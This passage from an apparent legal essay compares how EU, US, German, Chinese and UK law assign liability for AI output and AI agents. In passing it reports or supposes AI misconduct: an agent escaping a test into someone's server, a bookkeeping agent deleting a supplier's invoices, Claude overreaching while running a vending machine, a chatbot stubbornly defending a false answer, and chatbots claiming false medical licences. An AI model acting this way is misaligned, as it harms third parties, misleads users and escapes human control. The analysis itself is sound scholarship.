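Most of these duties depend on placing a model or system on the market or putting it into service, so how the Act applies is least certain before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. If an agent escaped from a simulated test into someone's server, a court might still treat the episode as excluded testing, even though it happened in the real world, because the developer was not trying the agent out there for its intended purpose.

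The preamble treats a developer's own model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a system that it supplies to others. It says the duties for models should not apply if the company uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps a laboratory's staff with research would seem to qualify for this exemption, while one that screens the conversations of a public chatbot probably would not. The rules on internal use are stricter for systems, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU, but this does little about a system that runs only outside the EU, for example in San Francisco.

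Article 55, by contrast, requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of the model as well as from its sale and use. This duty could cover the tests if the model later reaches the market, but it is hard to see when it would begin for a model that is never marketed.

The Commission has questioned developers before any court has decided whether the Act covers unreleased models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies supply other models in Europe, which presumably lets the Commission question them without first settling that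 question of coverage. A developer with nothing on the European market would be much harder to question.

### Where the product frame fits badly

Conformity assessment suits hazards that an engineer can measure before sale, such as a car's braking distance, which varies little from country to country. Whether a recruitment system discriminates depends partly on who applies, what the employer tells it to look for and what happens to the people it ranks low. The developer may know none of this when it certifies the system. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not adequately address the fairness of AI agents' decisions. The Act will help somewhat by requiring some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority of the results. A deployer can see the applicants, but the requirement starts only in December 2027 and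 covers only listed uses.

Like Pirvan, Prifti thinks AI resembles a service, but Prifti's reason is that AI's quality depends on the skill of the people who build it. Sharkey's point about mass production rebuts much of this argument, and Prifti expected the work of building AI to become more standardised. The harder problem for safety law is that a system keeps changing after its conformity assessment.

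Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, gives the example of a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, its developer retrains it every night for about a month and adds new fairness rules, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. The developer insists it is the same system, but many clinicians want a new assessment. Under the Act, it needs one if the changes were not foreseen in the first assessment and either affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. Ferrario proposes that developers describe that purpose precisely enough to test, and report in a standard format how well the system meets its requirements. The problem is worse for agents because their behaviour can change through memory and feedback without any update. Nannini and colleagues conclude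 that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

Some failures fall outside the list of high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer, and tried to contact security when told that it was a computer program. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Running a vending machine is not a high-risk use, and the losses were trivial. But the same tendency to act beyond its abilities would matter a great deal in an agent with access to a company's bank account, and that use might not be classed as high-risk either.

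### Bans and systemic risks

Defenders of the Act can reply that it is more than a product safety law. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and a conformity assessment cannot make any of them lawful.

The ninth ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It applies to systems built for that purpose, and also to systems where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer has not taken adequate precautions. An innocent purpose is therefore not a defence on its own. Yet the same amending law made the developer's purpose decisive for safety components. Legislators were evidently able to set purpose aside for harmful content that had already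 caused public outrage. They could have used the same wording for agents that break into other people's computers, but did not.

The reply is more convincing for the most capable models. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as one of the systemic risks that developers must assess. This is much closer to autonomous misbehaviour than anything in the high-risk list, and it does not depend on what the developer says the model is for. The code also regulates the company itself, which is more common in banking regulation than in product safety law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a duty to decide who inside the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides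 independent assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are mandatory. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including three non-profits and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for instance on computing use and test results, and the Commission to be ready to follow its questions with its own evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

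## AI as an online platform or information service

The AI Act gives duties to whoever builds an AI system, whereas internet law from the 1990s focuses on intermediaries, meaning services that carry or host other people's content. A forum with ten million posts cannot check each one in advance. If it were liable for all of them, as a newspaper is for its articles, it would probably close or delete anything risky. Legislators therefore partly shielded intermediaries from liability, leaving the victim to pursue the author.

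Laws differ in what an intermediary must do to keep its protection from liability. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, requires very little. The protection generally holds even after someone has told the platform that a post is false and damaging, although it does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, a host is protected only if it does not know about the illegal content or removes it promptly after finding out. The host has no general duty to search for illegal content.

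Both laws assume that there is an author to pursue. When a chatbot makes up a claim, there may not be one.

### Who created the content?

To rely on Section 230, a company must show that it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that another "information content provider" supplied that information. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* takes these requirements from a case about Instagram.

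The third condition is the problem for AI. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore both be content providers, and a platform that helped write a harmful passage cannot blame the user for all of it. But the statute also mentions software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which sounds a lot like AI summarization. According to GZERO Media, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond this, but his remark was not a ruling.

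The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that Section 230's liability shield can extend to generative AI platforms. It points to a 2023 Supreme Court case in which Twitter's recommendation algorithm served as a passive "pipe" for terrorist content. The analogy seems weak for generated text, because users had made the content that Twitter's algorithm recommended. The Court also decided the case under an anti-terrorism statute and did not interpret Section 230.

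Suppose someone looks up a restaurant and reads a false claim that it failed a hygiene inspection. A search engine may have linked to a blog that makes the claim, or quoted the blog. An AI summary may have confused the restaurant with another of a similar name. Or a chatbot may have generated the claim without consulting any page.

| How the claim appears | Section 230 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
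| Search link | Shielded, because the blogger is the author | Usually shielded until the company has notice |
| Quoted source | Shielded if the quotation is accurate | Usually the same, unless the service adopts the claim as its own |
| AI summary | Disputed: stronger if it only condenses the sources, weaker if it adds a claim | Disputed: German courts have disagreed |
| Wholly generated answer | Probably no shield | Probably no shield, because nobody else supplied the claim |

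The DSA's liability exemption for hosting covers information provided by a service's users. The DSA has no separate exemption for search engines, so national courts have had to fit them into the existing ones.

The user's prompt complicates the last row. If a rival restaurant owner tells a chatbot to write that the inspection went badly, the rival supplies the claim and the chatbot supplies the wording. Law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts may treat the two as co-creators, a status without clear precedent, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). The article also quotes Jess Miers, who finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately circumvents its reasonable safeguards. Section 230 doesn't account for such safeguards, because immunity under it depends on who created the content, not on how careful anyone was.

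### American rulings on generated content

On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, decided two cases about scam Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describes both.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, the claimants alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used generative AI to turn the scammers' message into new text and images. Seeborg held that the scammers had inspired the language but that it was "still the creation of Meta", and refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the claimants complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. That claim failed because the scammers alone had written the content and Meta's distribution tools were neutral.

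Meta also argued in *Bouck* that none of its staff had seen the advertisement because software had reviewed it. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and so could not claim "it had no idea what was going on". According to the blog, this skips the difficult question of when a machine knows something. That question matters even more in the EU, where a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content.

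Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* anyway in June. He reasoned that if Meta had made false statements that led the claimants to buy shares, their claim was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. The claimants therefore lost because of the same argument that had got them past Section 230. Another judge followed in two similar cases in July. The Section 230 ruling in *Bouck* is only one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, but the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson sees a trend. Its summary, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), cites *Bouck* and an earlier case, *Forrest v. Meta*, as signs that judges are becoming more reluctant to dismiss claims early if AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content.

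Most lawsuits about chatbots have not tested whether Section 230 protects AI companies. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that claimants rely on product liability, negligence, discrimination and defamation, and that judges often decide these claims without discussing Section 230. Defamation suits over AI output depend largely on what readers would believe and how careful the company was. In one suit over its chatbot, Character.AI did not raise Section 230 as a defense, according to Fortune (2025).

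A case against Elon Musk's company xAI may force courts to decide whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. Miller (2026) reports in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that three teenagers from Tennessee allege xAI's chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. A user may have supplied the photograph and the request, but Grok made the picture. Under a test that asks who created the content "in whole or in part", xAI looks like at least a co-creator. Musk's social network X has argued that Section 230 overrides a Minnesota law on election deepfakes, but a federal judge rejected that argument, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

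Courts still disagree about how to treat recommendation algorithms, which only select and rank what people post. Quinn Emanuel contrasts a 2024 federal appeal ruling against TikTok, which treated a personalised feed as potentially the platform's own product, with a 2025 New York ruling that protected such algorithms as editorial work. New York's highest court has since decided that social media services are not liable for the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*).

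Appeal courts may take a long time to settle how Section 230 applies to AI. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Meta could not immediately appeal a refusal to grant it Section 230 immunity. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects that online services will have to fight long and costly lawsuits. An AI company in the same position would probably have to hand over internal documents before an appeal court considered whether it was immune. That is bad for the company, but it could reveal evidence that an early dismissal would have kept private.

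### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26, the Munich Regional Court considered an AI summary much like the one about the restaurant. The case concerns AI Overviews, the generated texts that Google shows with its search results.

The claimants were two related publishers. One has twelve imprints and an online shop, Verlagshaus24, and the other publishes books and magazines about technology and history. When somebody typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for a scam. On 20 January 2026 this search produced an AI Overview that began with "yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies involved in subscription traps. It also gave advice to readers who had fallen for the alleged scam. A second search six days later produced much the same answer.

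The first source cited in both texts was a law firm's warning that was about a different business and did not mention the publishers. The publishers' lawyer complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyer used its online form. A similar text still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed, and a later version included a note not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

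German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes a violation, from an indirect interferer, who contributes to someone else's. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer and had to act only when notified of an obvious violation, under the rule the Federal Court of Justice set for search engines in 2018. The Munich judges held instead that the AI overviews were Google's own content.

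The judges gave most weight to the invented claims, since none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. The overviews also used their own wording and structure, beginning with the "yes". The judges held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms.

Google's lawyers relied on the reasons for the 2018 rule, which were that nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines and that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it finds. The court replied that links already make the internet usable, and that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. It also rejected the argument that users know they should check the links. Under German press law a newspaper is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article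 corrects it, and the judges saw no reason to treat an overview differently. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

Finally, the court asked whom the publishers could sue if Google had only a search engine's duties. They could not sue the law firm, which had never written about them, and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious. This is probably the best argument in the judgment. Intermediaries' protection from liability was acceptable to victims partly because they could pursue the author instead, and here there was no author other than Google.

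The ruling is narrower than some of the commentary suggests. The judges thought a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. They also noted that the DSA allows national courts to order even a genuine host to stop a violation. The publishers asked only for an injunction, so the judgment does not establish what damages Google would owe for the first false overview.

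Google also could not defend the statement about dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but this one rested on an invented connection. According to PPC Land, the court gave it less protection partly because an algorithm had produced it, so it did not express anyone's conviction.

The order bars Google from repeating eight listed claims about the publishing house and seven about the related company, including outside Germany. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of Google's managers. The publishers lost on two points because an alleged link with a debt collection agency was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true, and another alleged statement did not appear in either overview. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs.

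In June Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The case cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice because German procedure does not allow appeals to that court over interim injunctions. Vetrugno (2026) points out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that the court may have to consider the question anyway in a case from Hamm. Vetrugno thinks German courts are converging, since judges in Hamm, Hamburg and Frankfurt have all accepted some liability for AI output under different laws. But the claimant in the Frankfurt case lost because the summary was not false.

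### A different answer from Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached nearly the opposite view of the same kind of feature. The claimant in LG Berlin II (2026) distributed branded perfumes. When users asked for "scent twins" of one of them, the AI named cheap imitations and linked to their sellers, which the company said infringed its trade marks.

The court refused an injunction. Trademark infringement requires the defendant to use the mark in its own commercial communication and to control that use. The judges found that the search engine did not steer the content of the summaries and only created the technical conditions for presenting statements from other websites.

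The two results are compatible. The Berlin summaries repeated comparisons that sellers had made, while the connection in the Munich overviews was invented. Trade mark "use" is also a narrower concept than responsibility for a false statement. But the courts disagree about control. The Munich court reasoned that only the operator can influence the algorithm, and the Berlin court that the operator does not steer the text. Both descriptions are accurate, since Google designs the system but does not choose the sentences.

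The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that treating every generated response as the company's own statement could lead to overly restrictive moderation. That is a fair concern, but notice and removal work badly for generated text because an AI Overview, unlike a forum post, is written afresh for each search. There is no stored text to delete, and the same falsehood can reappear later in different words.

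### Duties for large services

The DSA also gives platforms duties that do not depend on who wrote the content. The strictest apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. These services must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their design and use, including the spread of illegal content, harm to minors, and effects on elections, public health and public security. They must also pay for independent audits and give data to vetted researchers. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

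ChatGPT doesn't fit neatly into the DSA's categories. An online platform spreads users' information to the public, and a private conversation does not. But the DSA defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", and ChatGPT can search the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Designating only the search function would leave unclear whether OpenAI also had to assess conversations that involve no search, such as the one in which ChatGPT allegedly told Scott Winters to stay in his recliner.

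Grok came under these rules through X, which the Commission designated in 2023. In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of women and children, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to its service. An individual victim could not easily raise that question in a lawsuit, and the answer does not depend on whether Grok's images count as X's own content. Similarly, Google Search has the duties of a very large search engine, while the Munich court treats its overviews as Google's own statements.

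The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that this includes chatbots that search several websites, and services where users share chatbots they have made. A chatbot that only talks to one person and does not search the web can fall outside the Act, even if the conversation is harmful. During the Grok affair, Ofcom could investigate X, where people had shared images Grok created, but said it could not investigate how the separate Grok service had created them. In February 2026 the government announced that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill to give all chatbot providers duties about illegal content.

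The British rules depended heavily on publication, so a company that produced an illegal image for one customer could avoid duties that applied once the customer posted it.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

In March 2026 US Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, published a discussion draft of a federal AI law that would treat AI companies less like platforms and more like product makers. It would roll back Section 230 and make AI developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, much like the bill by Durbin and Hawley.

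Removing the shield would not by itself make anyone liable, because a claimant still needs a legal wrong to sue over, which the product provisions would supply. The rollback might change little for a chatbot's own answers, since the shield probably does not cover them now. It would matter much more to forums and social networks that host what people write, including many that have nothing to do with AI. Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023, which Fortune also describes, would have removed the shield only from generative AI.

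Under the draft's product provisions, a court would examine how the developer designed and tested a system, whether or not anyone had published its output. A court could examine the bookkeeping agent in the same way, although intermediary law hardly applies to it.

### Actions without content

When that agent logs in to a supplier's system and deletes invoices, it publishes nothing, so the supplier has no post or image to name in a removal notice. A transparency report that counts illegal items and response times would not include the incident. The DSA requires hosts to tell the police if they learn of information suggesting a serious crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but deleting invoices would not meet that description.

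If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a whole, the systemic-risk rules would require OpenAI to assess risks to public security from the service's design, which could include agents that break into other people's computers. But designation depends on reaching 45 million users. A small firm that sells a bookkeeping agent to a few thousand shops will never come near that number, although one of its agents could do serious damage.

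In the United States, Section 230 should not block the supplier's lawsuit, because the suit would not treat the developer as a publisher. The supplier would have to rely on other law, such as the federal anti-hacking statute. A post in Techdirt's *negligence* archive describes an August 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" that the statute prohibits, and says the harder problem is working out which person.

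## AI as a service judged by the care taken

In law, "service" can mean carrying other people's content, but it can also mean work done for a customer, such as a doctor's consultation. A provider of this second kind of service is normally liable only for carelessness, not for a bad result.

The Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court for online disputes, has applied both meanings to AI. In one case, users of an AI platform created and shared models that generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court treated the platform as an intermediary that had contributed to its users' copyright infringement by failing to take reasonable precautions, as Hogan Lovells explains. In the other case, a company's own chatbot gave a wrong answer, and no other user was responsible.

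### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

A man surnamed Liang signed up for a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025, according to Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026). On 29 June he asked it about applying to a college, and it gave him false information about a campus. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* says the campus did not exist, while Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, says the chatbot got the location of the main campus wrong.

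Liang called the chatbot a liar. It insisted it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and told him he could sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It conceded only when he gave it the college's official admissions information. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the answer had made him miss a chance to apply and cost him money to check, and that the chatbot had promised compensation.

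The court dismissed the claim in a decision that it published in December 2025, and neither side appealed. It first considered whether the promise bound anyone. AI is not a person under Chinese law, so it cannot make a declaration of intent, the kind of statement by which somebody takes on a legal obligation. The promise was not the company's declaration either. The company had not used the chatbot to make or pass on an offer, and had never indicated that it would honour whatever the chatbot generated. The court also thought that people could not yet reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. (A Canadian tribunal had earlier held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger about fares.)

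The court then classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault. It gave four reasons:

- a general chatbot has no specific purpose, and there are no workable standards for inspecting its quality;
- the information it generates is not usually highly dangerous;
- the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control that information;
- strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

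Finally, the court asked whether the company had been careless. Liang claimed only pure economic loss, so he had to show that the company had broken a duty of care. That duty depends on the kind of content and where people use it. Providers must be strictest about content the law prohibits. Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao, commenting in the same newspaper, takes this to mean that a provider is at fault as soon as its chatbot generates such content.

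For merely inaccurate content, providers must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong and use the accuracy measures common in their industry. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) adds that providers must give timely warnings when a professional question concerns someone's safety or property. Services for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical standards.

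A later Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026) article reports that Liang's chatbot carried a notice telling users to treat its content as reference only and check it carefully. The company also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up documents before it answers. The court found no fault and no evidence of a loss, and concluded that the false answer had not affected the application.

### Would the reasoning survive an injury?

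Lawyers quoted in the later article considered the case unusual because Liang had suffered no obvious injury or loss, and because he had used a general chatbot rather than a robot or a specialised tool. Scott Winters, who blames his embolism on ChatGPT's medical advice, presents a much harder case, because the court could hardly say that the information was not dangerous.

The argument about inspection would also be weaker. Nobody can check every answer ChatGPT might give, but a claimant needs a standard only for the hazard that caused the injury. The Mount Sinai researchers used such a standard when they counted how often ChatGPT Health failed to offer crisis help. An expert could similarly simulate conversations about the symptoms of a blood clot and count how often the chatbot told the user to stay in a chair.

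Chinese courts already apply product law to some software. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes the case of a driver who bought an electric car and found its automatic emergency braking much more limited than the marketing had promised. Although the manual said that the system only assisted the driver, the court found it unreasonably dangerous because it fell short of the safety that consumers could reasonably expect. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, counted a similar notice in the company's favour, though its case concerned conversation, which is harder to test than braking.

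A government can also create standards when it wants them. In 2026, China's industry ministry published a system of standards for humanoid robots and other AI with a physical body, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

The innovation argument against strict liability applies to any type of harm, and strict liability would burden companies even more in injury cases because the awards are larger. But without it, an injured person who cannot prove fault bears the loss alone, which is much harder to accept after an embolism than after an afternoon wasted checking college websites. Carmakers also innovate under strict liability. Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, worries about a "chilling effect" while the technology is at an early stage. That concern is a reason to wait, but it will weaken as the industry matures.

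Winters might win under the Hangzhou approach even if ChatGPT were not classified as a product. ChatGPT's reminders to see a doctor allegedly became rarer, and its permanent notice that it can make mistakes is not a timely warning about a medical emergency. Liang would probably have lost in Europe too, because the new EU directive covers neither information as such nor pure economic loss.

### China's rules for AI services

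The court based its classification partly on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They require providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, but do not require every answer to be correct. Like China's other early AI rules, they focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection. An IAPP article notes that these early rules gave only limited guidance on AI agents and human-like companions.

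The government has since written separate rules for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The December 2025 draft applied to "products or services" (Cyberspace Administration of China, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, 2025), but the final text mentions only services (Japanese translation in City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The change may be only editorial, but it matches the Hangzhou classification.

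The duties are more specific than anything in the Hangzhou judgment. If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. It may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. It may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, and it must give elderly users guidance and prominent warnings.

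These rules also give the authorities information before anyone sues. A provider must assess its service's safety and send the report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The report must cover how the service recognises and handles users in crisis. This resembles the kind of inspection that the Hangzhou court thought unworkable for a general chatbot. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has suffered, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

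The rules exclude customer service, question-and-answer tools and work assistants unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. ChatGPT would be a difficult case. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, Winters says it often mixed its medical advice with spiritual guidance. That sounds more like companionship than a reference tool. At 55, however, he probably would not have counted as a minor or as elderly. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) criticises the rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable people and proposes taking mental condition into account.

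### Practising without a licence

Several American states are trying to regulate chatbots with the laws that reserve medicine, law and other professions for people with a licence. An unlicensed surgeon breaks the law even if the operation goes well, so a company cannot defend itself, as it could against a negligence claim, by showing how carefully it trained its chatbot.

Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI relies on this principle. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator describes finding a character, Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told Emilie he felt sad, empty and tired, and the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as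 a Doctor". It claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania when he asked about the state, and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

The state wants a court order to stop this. Its Medical Practice Act does not require proof that anyone was hurt, so the claim is useful for catching a danger early. But users create characters on the site, and the investigator's questions led Emilie towards claiming a false licence, so the company may argue that the conversation was fiction. The claim would also be harder to bring over a chatbot that gave bad medical advice without pretending to be a doctor.

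Spotlight PA reporters gave made-up symptoms to chatbots on companion and role-playing sites other than Character.AI, and those on five sites supplied false Pennsylvania licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). Texas has investigated Character.AI over chatbots posing as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that forbids using AI to provide therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative and similar support.

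A New York bill would let people claim damages from a chatbot's owner or operator. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026), the bill's sponsor, compares the chatbots it targets to a person who makes someone ill while impersonating a doctor. But the bill's wording covers more than impersonation. Dechert reports that it would bar "any substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed person may give. A chatbot might therefore break the law by correctly explaining a tenant's rights, even if it didn't claim to be a lawyer. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026 and has not passed, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

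### An opponent's legal bills

In the leading case about legal advice, Nippon Life, an insurer that was not using the chatbot, sued OpenAI. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings across two lawsuits. The filings included one invented citation.

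Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 for interfering with the settlement, abuse of process and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. OpenAI replies that users are responsible for misusing ChatGPT. It describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and also as a text predictor that cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Nippon Life answers that the intent was OpenAI's, because OpenAI trained the model. The case was still pending in October.

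Kalish points out that Illinois has a 1917 statute against corporations providing legal services, which seems to fit the case better, but Nippon Life relied on an older one about unlicensed individuals. The state's Supreme Court explained in 1841 that licensing protected people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". That reasoning applies more to Dela Torre than to Nippon Life, the insurer on the other side. The advice may have hurt her legal position, but the claim is for what it cost the insurer.

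### Ordinary care and people outside the conversation

A test based on care shows what a chatbot company told users, whether it kept up with its competitors, and what it did for people in distress. It shows less about problems the whole industry shares. The later Zhejiang Fazhi Bao article cites a February 2025 report from Tsinghua University in which several popular models gave false information more than 19% of the time on a test of factual accuracy. Everyday questions are probably easier, but if the usual precautions leave even 5% of answers wrong, a provider that takes them and warns its users will generally owe nothing for the errors.

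American negligence law defers less to custom. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, a federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tug owners did not supply them either. Courts have traditionally given custom more weight when they judge doctors. If AI companies persuade judges to treat them like professionals, they may get a more lenient test than the tug owners did.

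The other weakness concerns people who are not customers. Liang was asking on behalf of a sibling, who had more to lose from a wrong answer and may never have seen the notice on the screen. Some scholars would deliberately limit such claims. Xu (2025) argues in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that a provider whose chatbot violates someone's personal rights, such as their reputation, should not have to pay for further harm that follows from the content.

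The supplier whose records the bookkeeping agent deleted is in a worse position than Liang's sibling, because nobody had even asked the agent a question about the supplier. The developer can warn the shop that the agent makes mistakes, and the shop can accept the risk, but the supplier gets no warning and no choice. If other developers also let their agents act without approval, the supplier would struggle to prove under the Hangzhou test that the developer was careless. China's companion rules would not help either, since they exclude such work assistants.

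## AI output as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". It binds courts as well as legislatures, because a judge who awards damages for a statement is also using state power against it. An American company that was careless, or whose product was defective, can therefore still win a lawsuit if the claim would punish protected speech. AI companies invoke the amendment both to defend against lawsuits and to challenge statutes.

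### How the First Amendment changes a case

People in the United States and American citizens abroad have a First Amendment right to free speech. Corporations can invoke it because people speak through them. In 1983 a federal appeals court noted that a talking cat had no such right because it was not a person, and no court has yet given one to an AI system. An AI company therefore has to rely on its own rights or on those of its users, as the judge in *Garcia* let Character Technologies do.

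The court also asks whether the law targets speech for its content. A rule that switched off all chatbots for children at midnight would not, but a rule that forbade chatbots to discuss suicide would. How strictly the court reviews the law depends largely on the answer. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, explains how far apart the tests are:

| What the government restricts | What it must show |
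|---|---|
| Protected speech, because of its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law (strict scrutiny) |
| Speech that encourages crime | The speaker meant to cause imminent lawless action, and the speech was likely to cause it |
| False statements about a public figure | The speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true ("actual malice") |
| A tool for speaking, or the time, place or manner of speech | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, a reasonable fit, and other ways to say the same thing (intermediate scrutiny) |
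| Listening to somebody who has no right to speak | On Salib's reading, little more than a genuine and legitimate reason |

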